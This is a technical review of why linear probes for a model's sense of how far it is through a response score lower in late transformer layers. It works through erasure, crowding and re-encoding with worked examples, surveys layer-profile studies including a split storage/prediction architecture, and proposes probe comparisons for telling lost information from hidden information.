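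In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied the same incentive by training small transformers on sequences from artificial random processes with a few hidden states. For such a process, one can calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the hidden state after each token. In a process called Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token probabilities, and a linear regression recovered the beliefs accurately from the model's final layer.

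In another process, RRXOR, many of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same next-token probabilities and differ only in their predictions for later tokens. For this process, the regression did poorly on the final layer. Progress in the middle of a response is similar, because it matters for later tokens but not much for the next one.

However, the regression also did poorly on every other single layer of the RRXOR model, and succeeded only when it received all the layers together. The experiment therefore shows that the final layer need not represent a distinction irrelevant to the next token, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers represented the distinction clearly. It may also help explain why Merzouk and colleagues got better estimates of remaining length by combining all layers. The models were tiny, with 64-dimensional states and vocabularies of two or three tokens.

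If training doesn't reward a model for keeping information, it doesn't necessarily reward the model for deleting it. Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer model on an artificial task in which it had to compute a number at each position for use at later positions. The number was irrelevant to the current output, but it remained in the final hidden state with other leftovers from earlier layers, and the output matrix gave them all no weight. Late layers of a language model could likewise leave a progress estimate intact, unless their other computations happen to damage it.

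### Possible causes of a fall

A layer could erase some or all of the progress signal by writing its negative into the residual stream. A model might do this if the signal interfered with its choice of the next token. Csordás and colleagues looked for cancellation of any kind by measuring whether each layer's update pointed with or against the existing residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, updates pointed against the stream in much of the first half of the network but mostly with it in the second half, the opposite of what one would expect if late layers mainly erased information. But the measure covers the whole state, so it could easily miss the erasure of one small signal among many.

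Late layers could instead add unrelated content along the directions that carry the signal. The signal would still be there, but the probe would read it mixed with that content. This is crowding. Here, "overwriting" means erasure or crowding caused by the computation of the next token.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* examines eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models and finds that layer updates grow by up to ten times in roughly the last fifth of the network. The updates also concentrate on fewer directions and line up with the output matrix. The layer at 86% depth, where Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured the fall, would typically be inside this stretch, and the one at 57% would not. Whether such updates crowd out a progress signal depends on which directions the signal occupies. If it is spread over many directions and the new content occupies only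 a few, a probe can rely on the rest.

Re-encoding means the signal stays in the state but changes form. A newly trained linear probe can still read a signal that has moved to other directions, but it may fail if the signal's relationship to the state becomes nonlinear. Suppose p is progress minus its average, and s is randomly +1 or −1. If one coordinate contains s × p and another contains s, a linear probe has an R² of zero, because neither coordinate is correlated with p. Multiplying the two coordinates recovers p exactly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, where total information is high but usable information is low.

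The signal could also stay the same size while the rest of the residual stream grows. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the sum has a typical length of √L after L layers. A signal of length 1 would then be about 24% of the state's length after 18 layers and 17% after 34.

States in trained models can grow much faster than this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that states in standard models became up to 120 times as long as those in a design that avoids the growth. This growth makes it harder for one late layer to replace the whole state, though cancelling a single small signal may still be easy. If a signal only shrinks relative to the state, an ideal linear probe can still read it by using larger weights. The shrinking can make the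 signal harder to read if the probe's training penalises large weights or if the researchers store the states at low precision.

The probe itself may be at fault. A linear probe has one weight for every coordinate, and a state can have thousands of coordinates. For plain least squares with normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error on new data is

expected error = best possible error × (1 + d / (N − d − 1))

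where d is the number of coordinates and N the number of independent training examples. Suppose a state has 2,500 coordinates and the best possible R² is 0.80. With 25,000 examples, the probe would reach about 0.78, but with 5,000 it would reach only 0.60. Too little data also exaggerates differences between layers. With 5,000 examples, layers with best possible scores of 0.80 and 0.75 would appear to score 0.60 and 0.50. Tokens from the same response are not independent, so a dataset with millions of tokens can have a much smaller effective N.

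Finally, the probe may never have relied on the model's own estimate of progress. Part of its score may come from the position of the current token, or from the token itself if certain words are common near the beginning or end. If late layers replace information about the current token with information about the next one, these cues could fade. The probe's score would then fall in those layers even if the model's forecast of total length stayed equally readable.

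### A worked example

A small example shows how differently these causes can affect a linear probe. Let p be the progress signal, with a variance of 1. In the middle layer, one coordinate of the state contains

x = p + e

where e is unrelated noise with a variance of 0.25. The best linear probe on this coordinate has an R² equal to the signal's share of the total variance:

R² = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80

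Now suppose a late layer adds g, content about the next token that is unrelated to p and e and has a variance of 1. The coordinate becomes p + e + g, and the R² falls to 1 / 2.25 = 0.44.

But the probe receives the whole state. If another coordinate contains a clean copy of g, the probe can give the first coordinate a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of −0.8. The result is

0.8 × (p + e + g) − 0.8 × g = 0.8 × (p + e)

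This removes g completely, and the R² returns to 0.80.

Statisticians call a variable like the copy of g a suppressor. It carries no information about the label on its own, but it improves the prediction by removing noise from another variable. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses nearly the same two-variable set-up, without e, and there the probe recovers the label perfectly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can still predict the disease better when given the patient's age. A coordinate can therefore have a large probe weight just because it helps to subtract something else, so the weights don't show where the progress signal is.

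If the late layer instead erases most of the signal by adding −0.9p to the original coordinate, 0.1p + e remains. The signal's variance is now 0.01 and the noise's is still 0.25, so the R² is 0.01 / 0.26, or about 0.04. Knowing g doesn't help. The probe can regain accuracy only if the signal, or a copy of the noise e, exists somewhere else in the state.

The table adds some less tidy cases. Researchers often penalise large weights so that a probe with thousands of coordinates does not fit chance patterns. The last column shows the R² with such a penalty, when training minimises the mean squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. The noise n in the fifth row has variance 0.25.

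| What the late layer does | What the probe receives | R² without penalty | R² with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p + e | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Adds g | p + e + g | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Adds g, with a clean copy elsewhere | p + e + g, and g | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Adds g, with a faint copy elsewhere | p + e + g, and 0.1g | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Adds g, with a noisy copy elsewhere | p + e + g, and g + n | 0.69 | 0.68 |
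| Cancels 90% of the signal | 0.1p + e | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Shrinks the whole coordinate | 0.1p + 0.1e | 0.80 | 0.17 |

Crowding lowers the best possible score only when the probe cannot fully subtract the new content, because no copy of it exists or the copy is noisy. Even with a clean copy, crowding can lower the actual score if the researchers have too little data to learn the subtraction reliably, or if they penalize large weights to compensate. With a faint copy, for example, the probe needs a weight of −8 to remove g. The penalty keeps the probe from using a weight that large, so the probe scores 0.48, hardly better than with no copy.

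In a real model, a probe will probably find at least a partial copy of g. Late layers mostly add information about the next token, and they write it strongly enough for the output matrix to use. Crowding should therefore often do less damage than you would expect from the size of the late updates.

The last row also shows that a layer cannot always erase a signal cleanly. If the layer can read only x, not p and e separately, it can subtract 0.9x but not 0.9p. The signal and the noise then shrink together, so a probe without a penalty still scores 0.80. To lower the score to 0.04, the layer needs a better estimate of p than the coordinate provides, perhaps from other coordinates or attention to other positions.

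A small fall in a profile can have any of these causes. If a layer cancelled only 30% of the signal, the coordinate would contain 0.7p + e and the R² would be 0.66. Crowding with a noisy copy gives 0.69, so the fall would look almost the same in either case.

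## Does predicting the next token overwrite other information?

The late fall in progress signals could be part of a wider pattern in which the last layers of a language model lose many kinds of information while predicting the next token. Researchers have measured layer profiles for many other variables, from the sentiment of a sentence to a number hidden in a long document, and only some of those profiles fall toward the end of the network.

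The most direct evidence on the cause comes from a November 2026 experiment with small models that store context in one set of hidden states and predict the next token in another. The states that store context kept the identity of the previous token, which an ordinary model largely lost in its last two layers. However, the identity of the previous token differs from progress in important ways.

### Layer profiles for other variables

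*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used the hidden states of each layer to represent texts, and tested them on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts. Some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

The number of tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the final layer is compared with the best of all the others. If a model had 24 equally good layers and only noise separated their scores, some earlier layer would beat the last one in about 23 tasks out of 24. Noise is unlikely to produce an average advantage of 16%, but could account for much of an advantage of 2%.

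Skean and colleagues suggest that the final layer can become too specialized in the model's training task. The same pattern appeared in BERT, which learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides rather than to predict the next token. If specialization is the cause, it isn't limited to models that write from left to right.

The survey by Batra and colleagues is larger, and late layers look better in it. It contains 617 layer profiles, each for one combination of model, dataset, probe type and readout (the token state, or average of states, that the probe receives). The table shows how often the best layer was in the first, middle or last third of the network.

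| Task | Profiles | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a text | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Classifying a pair of sentences | 158 | 13.3% | 30.4% | 56.3% |
| Rating sentence similarity | 82 | 13.4% | 40.2% | 46.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 90 | 33.3% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| All | 617 | 29.7% | 22.7% | 47.6% |

Almost half of the profiles peak in the last third of the layers rather than the middle, though not necessarily at the last layer. In a subset of 383 profiles, all from models similar to BERT, the last layer was the best in 23.5% of cases and among the best three in 38.9%. On average, the best layer scored 3 percentage points higher than the last.

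Only 48 of the profiles come from transformers that generate text from left to right. The four models have at most about half a billion parameters, and all 48 profiles are for multiple-choice questions. The median best layer was at 54% depth, and three-quarters of the best layers were at 69% depth or earlier, which resembles the middle peak for progress. However, 37 of the 48 profiles also had a layer in the first third within one percentage point of the best. Many of these curves must be close to flat, so the exact position of the peak means little.

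### A hidden number that fades

Late layers do clearly worse when the variable is a specific fact from much earlier in the text. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models, each with 18 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, not counting embeddings. One model uses ordinary attention in every layer. The other six alternate ordinary attention with a substitute that needs less compute, which either covers only a window of recent tokens or compresses earlier tokens into a running summary.

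The researchers hid one of eight numbers in each of 10,000 texts of 16,000 tokens and ended each text with a question about the number. They then trained a linear classifier at every layer to identify the number from the final token's hidden state. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The layers in the table run from 0 to 17.

| Substitute for ordinary attention | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 17 | Fall (points) |
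|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 95.3% | 74.9% | 20.4 |
| Window of 128 tokens | 13 | 85.0% | 67.7% | 17.3 |
| Window of 512 tokens | 11 | 87.3% | 60.0% | 27.3 |
| Window of 2,048 tokens | 11 | 72.8% | 45.5% | 27.3 |
| Lightning Attention (running summary) | 11 | 89.1% | 63.4% | 25.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet (running summary) | 13 | 77.5% | 55.6% | 21.9 |
| Mamba-2 (running summary) | 13 | 78.2% | 35.8% | 42.4 |

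With 2,000 test texts, the standard error of each accuracy is about one point, so chance cannot explain falls of this size. Qiao and colleagues suggest that later layers blend the retrieved number into more abstract representations, where it is harder for a simple classifier to separate, but they did not test this. On the ordinary model, a small neural network's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 54.9%, an even larger fall than the linear classifier's.

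Another possible explanation is that the numbers, which run from 31415920 to 31415927, differ only in the last digit. Tokenizers usually split a number this long into several tokens. If this one does, the token right after the question is the same in all eight cases, and the model doesn't have to produce the distinguishing digit until a few tokens later. Predicting the next token then doesn't require the final state at the probed position to separate the eight numbers, just as it requires little information about progress in the middle of a response.

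In the hybrid models, accuracy also falls sharply at some layers well before the end. In the model with a 128-token window, it drops from 76.6% at layer 9 to 61.5% at layer 10, then rises to 75.8% at layer 11. Layer 10 has the short window and layer 11 has ordinary attention, so layer 11 can retrieve the number again from earlier positions. A fall at one position therefore doesn't mean the model as a whole has lost the information. But after layer 13, the remaining layers with ordinary attention no longer restore the accuracy.

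### A peak at the final layer

In at least one model, information about how to solve a problem seems to be most available at the very end. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) studied two models on the GSM8K maths problems. Both do much better when they write out their reasoning. Qwen 2.5 7B answers 89.2% of the problems correctly when it does so and 19.8% when it doesn't.

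The researchers took the hidden state of one token from the written reasoning and copied it into the same layer at the last position of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer. They then let the model continue and checked its final answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this worked best at layer 17 of 32, where it succeeded 32.7% of the time. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it worked best at the last of the 28 layers, where it succeeded 35.3% of the time, compared with 24.4% at the worst layer.

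This method measures how a hidden state affects the model's output, not what a probe can read in it. The final-layer result also has a fairly simple explanation. Copying a state there can change only the first token of the answer, and if that token is a word from the middle of an explanation, the model may go on explaining instead of answering immediately.

This would fit another result from Mehrafarin and colleagues. In Qwen 2.5 7B, states copied from verbs led to a correct answer 47.4% of the time, compared with only 11.5% for states copied from the numbers in a calculation. The final layer may therefore hold a good opening for a solution but not the solution itself.

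The late peaks in the survey by Batra and colleagues are firmer exceptions because they come from probes. The late peaks that Dong and colleagues found for upcoming content are also firmer exceptions.

### Separate states for storage and prediction

The studies so far compare layers in finished models. They don't change what the final layers have to do, so they can't show that next-token prediction causes a decline. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) changed the final layers' task.

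In an ordinary transformer, each hidden state both stores context for later positions and helps to predict the next token. Kim built models that divide these jobs between two streams of hidden states, each with its own weights. In the main design, called Sequential, the streams work as follows:

1. The storing stream processes the text much as an ordinary transformer does, with each position attending to itself and earlier positions.
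2. The predicting stream starts again from a new vector for the current token. Each of its layers attends to the final layer of the storing stream, at the current and earlier positions. It never attends to other predicting states, and it writes nothing back to the storing stream.
3. The model computes the next-token probabilities from the last predicting state alone.

The top of the storing stream therefore doesn't compute the output. Training still shapes it, but only through what the predicting stream reads from it.

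Kim's reference transformer has 12 layers, 768-dimensional hidden states and 92 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary tables. A Sequential model with six storing and six predicting layers matches it in parameters and computation. Kim also trained a version with 12 layers in each stream, which has twice as many parameters. Kim trained each model on 20 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web text, and trained the main models twice from different random starting points.

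The probe's task was to identify the previous token. At "Lovelace" in "Ada Lovelace", the correct output is "Ada". A model can use this information to copy earlier text. When "Ada" appears again, an attention head can attend to the earlier "Lovelace", because its previous token was "Ada", and raise the probability that "Lovelace" comes next.

The split models rely on such records. Kim disabled the three attention heads in the storing stream that attend most strongly to the previous token. Loss on tokens that the model could have copied from earlier text rose by 0.095 to 0.202, compared with 0.007 to 0.020 when Kim disabled other heads.

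At each layer, Kim trained a linear probe to choose among the 8,192 most common tokens and a category for the rest. Each probe's score is its average loss (the negative natural log of the probability it gives the correct token), so lower is better. A rule that guesses the previous token from the current token alone has a loss of 5.24, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.5% for the correct answer.

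In the ordinary transformer, the loss rises from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, and the typical probability of the correct token falls from 11.5% to 1.9%. The final layer's advantage over the simple rule is about 41% of layer 10's.

In the larger Sequential model, the loss at layer 12 of the storing stream is only 2.03. The extra parameters don't explain this, because the smaller version, which is the same size as the transformer, reaches 1.95 at the top of its six storing layers. The two training runs of a Sequential model with 327 million parameters gave losses of 1.99 and 1.98.

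The predicting stream loses information about the previous token, though more gradually than the ordinary transformer does. In the larger Sequential model, the loss of a probe for the previous token rises from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12. Over the same layers, a probe for the next token improves, reaching a loss of 3.51. The storing stream never predicts the next token well. At its top layer, the next-token probe has a loss between about 4.8 and 5.1 in the split models of this size, which is not much better than guessing from the current token.

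### What the split isolates

The storing stream carries the previous token through all 12 layers, so depth alone does not remove it. But Kim's comparison changes both whether the stream has to compute the output and whether training rewards keeping the previous token. The transformer's final state feeds only the output step, so training does not reward keeping the token there. In Sequential, every predicting layer reads the final storing state, so training strongly rewards keeping it. The transformer's last layers might lose the previous token because the output computation overwrites it, or the storing stream might keep it only because training rewards that.

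Kim tested two other designs that help distinguish these possibilities. In Two-tower, the first predicting layer reads the first storing layer, the second reads the second, and so on. Only the last predicting layer reads the top of the storing stream.

State–Prediction Separation is an earlier design that gives each token a storing slot and a predicting slot, and runs both through the same weights. Each layer reads the storing states from the layer below, so nothing reads the top layer's storing states.

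| Design | What reads the top state | Previous-token loss there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 12 layers | The output step | 3.98 |
| State–Prediction Separation, 12 layers | Nothing | 2.70 |
| Two-tower, 12 + 12 layers | The last predicting layer | 2.93 |
| Two-tower, 6 + 6 layers | The last predicting layer | 2.09 |
| Sequential, 12 + 12 layers | All 12 predicting layers | 2.03 |
| Sequential, 6 + 6 layers | All 6 predicting layers | 1.95 |

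Information does seem easier to read when other layers use it. With 12 storing layers, the previous token is easier to read when all the predicting layers depend on the top state (2.03) than when only one does (2.93). With six storing layers, the difference is small.

The State–Prediction Separation row is the most informative. Training doesn't reward the model for keeping the previous token in its top storing state, yet the loss there is 2.70, much lower than the transformer's 3.98. The exact figure is uncertain because the two training runs gave about 2.40 and 3.00, but both are well below 3.98. In the same model's predicting slots, the loss ends at 4.29.

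So a state can keep this information even when nothing uses it, as long as the state isn't also producing the next-token prediction. This makes it more likely that the information is lost because the output computation overwrites it than because it goes unused. The comparison is not a perfect control, because the storing and predicting slots hold different content from the start and may respond differently to the same weights.

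If one stream handles both jobs badly, separating them should also improve the model's predictions. The smaller Sequential model has a next-token loss of 2.801, compared with 2.865 for the transformer of equal size, though not all of this gain comes from separate hidden states.

Kim also trained a model whose predicting layers read the final storing state but continue from the existing residual stream instead of starting a fresh one. Its loss is 2.826, so 0.039 of the 0.064 improvement remains without a fresh stream, and the fresh stream accounts for the other 0.025. The continued-stream result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that storage and prediction interfere with each other when they share a stream, and that this raises the loss modestly.

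The transformer's last two layers could make the previous token harder to read by erasing it, crowding it out with next-token content or re-encoding it. A linear probe would lose accuracy in each case, so this evidence doesn't show how it happens.

### Comparisons of training tasks

Kim changed the architecture and kept the training task. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) did the reverse in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained one six-layer transformer to predict the next word, another to fill in masked words and a third to translate, all with the same layer design, data and starting weights. For translation they studied the encoder, which processes the source sentence for a separate decoder and makes no predictions itself.

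To estimate how much a hidden state revealed about its own input token, they sorted the states from 5 million token occurrences into 10,000 clusters at each layer. They then measured how much knowing the cluster reduced uncertainty about the token. The three models gave different profiles:

- In the next-word model, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the next token grew.
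- In the translation encoder, information about the input token fell much less sharply.
- In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, where the model has to output that token.

The recovery shows that the top layers make a token's identity easier to find when the training task requires it. The contrast between the other two models also matches older results on recurrent networks cited by Voita and colleagues. In those networks, information about sentence structure peaked below the top layer of a language model but kept increasing up to the top layer of a translation encoder.

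Voita and colleagues also tracked position, one of the two components of a progress label. For each of many occurrences of the same word, they found the five others with the most similar hidden states and checked how far away their positions were. In the next-word and masked-word models, similarity depended less on position in higher layers. In the translation encoder, the states were still noticeably ordered by position at the last layer.

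This is the older evidence most closely related to progress, and it suggests that position information may fade in a next-word model when the output doesn't need it. But the models processed single sentences, and their input vectors contained an explicit code for position. In Qwen3 and Llama, position enters through attention instead, so the information may follow a different path through the layers.

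Clusters and nearest neighbours mostly reflect the largest differences between hidden states. If later layers add a lot of new content, an older signal can disappear from these measures even though a trained probe can still recover it easily. The translation encoder is also ambiguous in the same way as Kim's storing stream, because it does not produce the output and another network depends on what it stores.

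Kim's experiment improves on this in two ways. The probes are trained specifically to detect the previous token, so they can find it even when it makes up little of the hidden state. Both streams also belong to a model that predicts the next token, so the difference between translating and writing can't explain the results.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked for lost signal during training as well as across layers. The target was how badly the model would predict each token, after controlling for its confidence in its top choice. In GPT-2, a linear probe's output had a correlation with this target of 0.288 at layer 8, the best layer, and 0.282 at layer 11, so the signal was only slightly weaker at the later layer.

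Carmichael also tracked two Pythia models through training, both with hidden states of the same width. Both had a readable signal at the earliest checkpoint. The 1-billion-parameter model kept it to the end, but in the 1.4-billion-parameter model the signal almost disappeared while next-token prediction continued to improve. Better prediction can therefore come with the loss of another readable signal, but it doesn't always. The loss affected every layer Carmichael measured, so it differs from a decline confined to late layers.

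### From the previous token to progress

Kim's result makes overwriting a plausible explanation for a fall in a progress signal in the late layers. But applying the result to progress assumes that the last layers handle very different kinds of information in the same way.

The previous token is in the text, and a model can retrieve it with a single attention step. Estimating progress also requires a forecast of the total length, which may depend on many features of the text, such as the difficulty of the question or the step the solution has reached. Late layers could keep some of those features because they help predict the next token, and lose others. They could therefore damage the progress signal only partly, even if they removed most of the information about the previous token.

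Token identity can also take more information to specify than progress. Identifying one of more than 8,000 tokens takes up to 13 bits, while identifying one of ten equally common progress bins takes 3.3. A model could represent progress along a few directions, but token identity probably needs many. Late layers also have to represent the next token's identity, which seems more likely to interfere with the identity of another token than with a single number like progress. The jump from 2.16 to 3.98 therefore probably overstates how much output computation affects the progress signal.

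The depths don't match well either. In Kim's 12-layer transformer, the probe still reads the previous token well at layer 10, which is 83% depth. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that progress accuracy had already fallen at 86% depth. If output computation takes up the same share of every network, Kim's effect has barely begun at the depth where theirs is already visible. Larger models may start output computation proportionally earlier, but Kim's data can't show whether they do.

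The hidden-number experiment by Qiao and colleagues is a better match in this respect. In their ordinary model, probe accuracy peaks at 95.3% at layer 10 and then declines steadily. At the two layers closest to 86% depth, it is 86.8% and 82.1%. Measured above chance, the probe keeps 90% and 84% of its peak accuracy. The late progress probes of Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues kept a similar share, 84% to 92% of the middle probes' accuracy. A gradual loss of this size can therefore occur with other information, but the similarity doesn't prove a common cause, and the hidden number is again a fact about the past.

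Model size adds more uncertainty. Kim's transformer has 92 million parameters, and the 327-million-parameter replication of the probes covers only Sequential, so it doesn't show whether a larger ordinary transformer has the same late jump. Bigger models have wider hidden states, which should leave more room for both old and new information. Yet the largest of the three models that Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues tested had the biggest fall in progress accuracy. This is only weak evidence against a benefit from width, because that model also had the highest accuracy in its middle layers and so had further to fall.

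Kim's probes also miss some information that a linear reading could find. At the transformer's final layer, the next-token probe has a loss of 3.69, while the model's own output step, which is also linear after it rescales the state, has a loss of 2.87. The two figures come from different test tokens, but the gap is large enough to suggest that limited training raised the probe's loss. The same may be true of the previous-token probe. If so, part of the jump in the last two layers could reflect information that is harder to learn from limited examples, as crowding would predict.

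Kim has released the trained models, so researchers could test this more directly. They could take complete documents, label each token with the fraction of the document written so far, and train a progress probe at every layer of both streams. If output computation causes the late fall, progress should remain readable at the top of the storing stream and become harder to read in the later predicting layers. A similar fall in the storing stream would point to a different cause.

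## Comparing probes to tell lost from hidden

A linear probe's lower score on a late layer could mean that the layer has deleted the progress signal, buried it or recoded it. The same ambiguity affects probes for other variables. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that in Pythia-1.4B, the gap between the best layer's probe score and the final layer's grew to 0.317 over training, but adds that this "does not show that information disappears at the final layer".

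Six comparisons can narrow down the cause. Each one changes the probe or the stored hidden states, so researchers can run it without generating new text. For the progress signal, they have run only parts of three of these comparisons.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

If late layers keep the signal in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, a more flexible probe should recover it. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer:

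output = W₂ · g(W₁ · h)

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and g is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Without g, the two matrices would combine into one and the probe would be linear. The nonlinearity lets the probe approximately multiply two coordinates, which is necessary to recover a signal stored as s × p beside a separate copy of s.

Researchers train a linear probe and an MLP probe at every layer and compare how their scores change. Suppose the linear probe scores 36% in the middle layers and 32% in the late ones. If the MLP scores 39% and 38%, most of the linear probe's drop came from the signal being encoded nonlinearly in the late layers. If the MLP scores 39% and 35%, it does better than the linear probe in both places but drops just as much. Erasure would produce this second result. Crowding would too, at least when the signal and the added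 content are normally distributed, because the best possible predictor is then linear.

The first version of the paper by Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues, from 2025, comes closest to this test on progress. Its probes for DeepScaleR-1.5B scored 45.2% at layer 8, 47.2% at layer 16 and 45.5% at layer 24, the same three depths as in the 2026 version. The fall from layer 16 to layer 24 is 1.7 points, the same as for the 2026 linear probes.

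The 2025 version calls its probe a "single-layer MLP" but gives only an input size (the hidden state) and an output size (the bins), and mentions no hidden layer. A network that maps one to the other in a single layer is a linear probe, so both versions may have used the same kind. If the 2025 probe did have a hidden layer, the matching falls in accuracy would suggest that the missing information is not in a simple nonlinear code.

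The setups must also differ in other ways, since the 2025 accuracies are 16.5 to 16.7 points higher at all three depths. The match is therefore only suggestive, and the 1.7-point fall in this model could also be due to chance.

Eisenstadt and colleagues tried a small neural network (an MLP) at the final layer, and it did no better than their linear probe. This is evidence against a simple nonlinear code there, but they trained on only about 120 responses per model and dataset, and an MLP may need more. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), which probes models for signs of misconceptions, the MLP did worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons on a dataset of 565 examples, but slightly better in all 12 on a dataset of 15,384.

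Studies of other variables have used MLPs to argue that information is missing. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, an MLP raised the last layer's score for spatial relations only from 0.066 to 0.086. A linear probe given only the caption's words, without their order, scored 0.359. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) concludes that CLIP's final summary state has lost the relation. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a study of how four audio-language models represent features of speech beyond the words, the MLP scored between 4.1 points lower and 0.4 points higher than the linear probe at 19 layers. The paper cites this as evidence that the linear probes had found nearly all the information present.

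That second conclusion is too strong. An MLP can closely imitate a linear probe, so one that scores 4 points lower was not trained well enough. The same applies to the hidden-number experiment by Qiao and colleagues, where the MLP's accuracy at its best layer was also below the linear probe's. A low score from a badly trained MLP doesn't rule out a nonlinear code. In this test, an MLP that beats the linear probe is much more informative than one that doesn't, provided that it gains more on late layers than on middle ones.

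### Adding a middle layer to a late one

Researchers can also keep the probe linear and give it more input. They train one probe on the late state alone and another on the late and middle states joined end to end. For the first probe, zeros replace the middle state so that both inputs have the same length. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the middle state adds. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the general method.

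For a continuous label such as progress, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows that this comes down to a difference in R²:

gain = R²(late and middle) − R²(late)

Running the comparison in both directions shows whether each state adds something to the other. Suppose a linear probe reaches an R² of 0.80 on the middle state, 0.75 on the late state and 0.80 on the two together. Adding the middle state to the late one raises R² by 0.05, but adding the late state to the middle one doesn't raise it, so the late state has become strictly less useful to a linear probe. If the two together reach 0.86, each state gives the probe something the other doesn't.

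*How High Is 0.6?* also divides the gain by the headroom, which is the difference between the baseline's score and the best score possible from the full input. For progress, that best score is below 1 because the same text can have continuations of different lengths. If it were 0.90, a gain of 0.05 over a late-layer score of 0.75 would be a third of the headroom.

Merzouk and colleagues ran a broader version of this comparison. On Qwen3-4B, their probe on the states of all layers had a lower error than the probe on any single layer. This does not show that the late layers had lost something that only the earlier ones could supply. The all-layers probe also beat the probe on every middle layer, so the same reasoning would mean that the middle layers had lost something too.

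An all-layers probe can outperform any single-layer probe even if all layers are equally readable. Suppose a middle layer contains p + e₁, with the same variances as in the earlier worked example, and late layers replace this with another estimate, p + e₂, whose noise is independent but equally large. Each layer alone gives an R² of 0.80, so the profile is flat. A probe that reads both can average them, which halves the noise variance and raises R² to 0.89.

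The extra information could also come from early layers, which clearly encode the current token's identity. The all-layers probe also has a longer input, which in Qwen3-4B is 37 times the length of a single state.

A fairer test would compare adding a middle layer to a late-layer probe with adding another late layer, so that both probes have equally long inputs. Neighbouring layers probably add little. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) combined adjacent layers to detect reasoning errors, and going from two layers to three improved the score by less than the width of its uncertainty interval. If a middle layer helps a late progress probe much more than a neighbouring layer does, the late layer has lost usable information. No published study appears to have made this comparison for progress.

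### Reusing a middle-layer probe

Training a new probe at every layer hides any change in the signal's direction. To see such changes, researchers train a probe on a middle layer, freeze its weights, and apply it to states from late layers. They then train a new probe on the same late-layer states and compare the two probes' results.

The frozen probe can fail just because hidden states grow with depth. Its output may then be too large or too small, even if it still rises and falls with progress. The squared correlation between output and label is unaffected by errors of scale and offset, so researchers should report it beside R².

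In the table, the middle-layer coordinate contains p + e, where the noise e has variance 0.25 as before. The best probe gives this coordinate a weight of 0.8. The added content g has variance 1.

| What the late layers do | Frozen probe, R² | Frozen probe, squared correlation | New probe, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shrink the coordinate to a tenth | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
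| Add g, with a clean copy elsewhere | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Add g, with no copy | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Move p + e to another coordinate and leave unrelated noise behind | −0.16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cancel 90% of the signal | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A low R² for the frozen probe means little by itself, because five different changes each produce one. The squared correlation identifies shrinking, and the new probe shows whether the information is still linearly readable.

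Other signals often keep their direction across many layers of a network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), a probe for a model's preferences trained at any layer from 26 to at least 59 worked well on all the others in that range, but probes did not transfer well between the early and late halves of the network. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found an even sharper boundary in a small puzzle-solving model. Probes from layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on one another's layers, while probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer.

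If progress behaves like these signals, its direction probably stops changing by the middle of the network, and a frozen middle-layer probe should still track progress at 86% depth. Nobody seems to have tested this. Merzouk and colleagues moved trained probes between datasets, but not between layers.

### Rescaling, penalties and more data

A late state may contain a usable signal that training fails to find, because the signal is faint and a probe needs large weights to read it. Batra and colleagues point out that large weights also amplify chance patterns in the training data. How much harm this does depends on the labels and on how the researchers penalise large weights.

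Researchers can address this by standardising every coordinate to the same spread, trying a range of penalties separately at each layer, and retraining with more responses. The table shows the R² of a linear probe on four late states from the worked example as the penalty on squared weights gets lighter.

| What the late layers do | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add g, with a faint copy (0.1g) elsewhere | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
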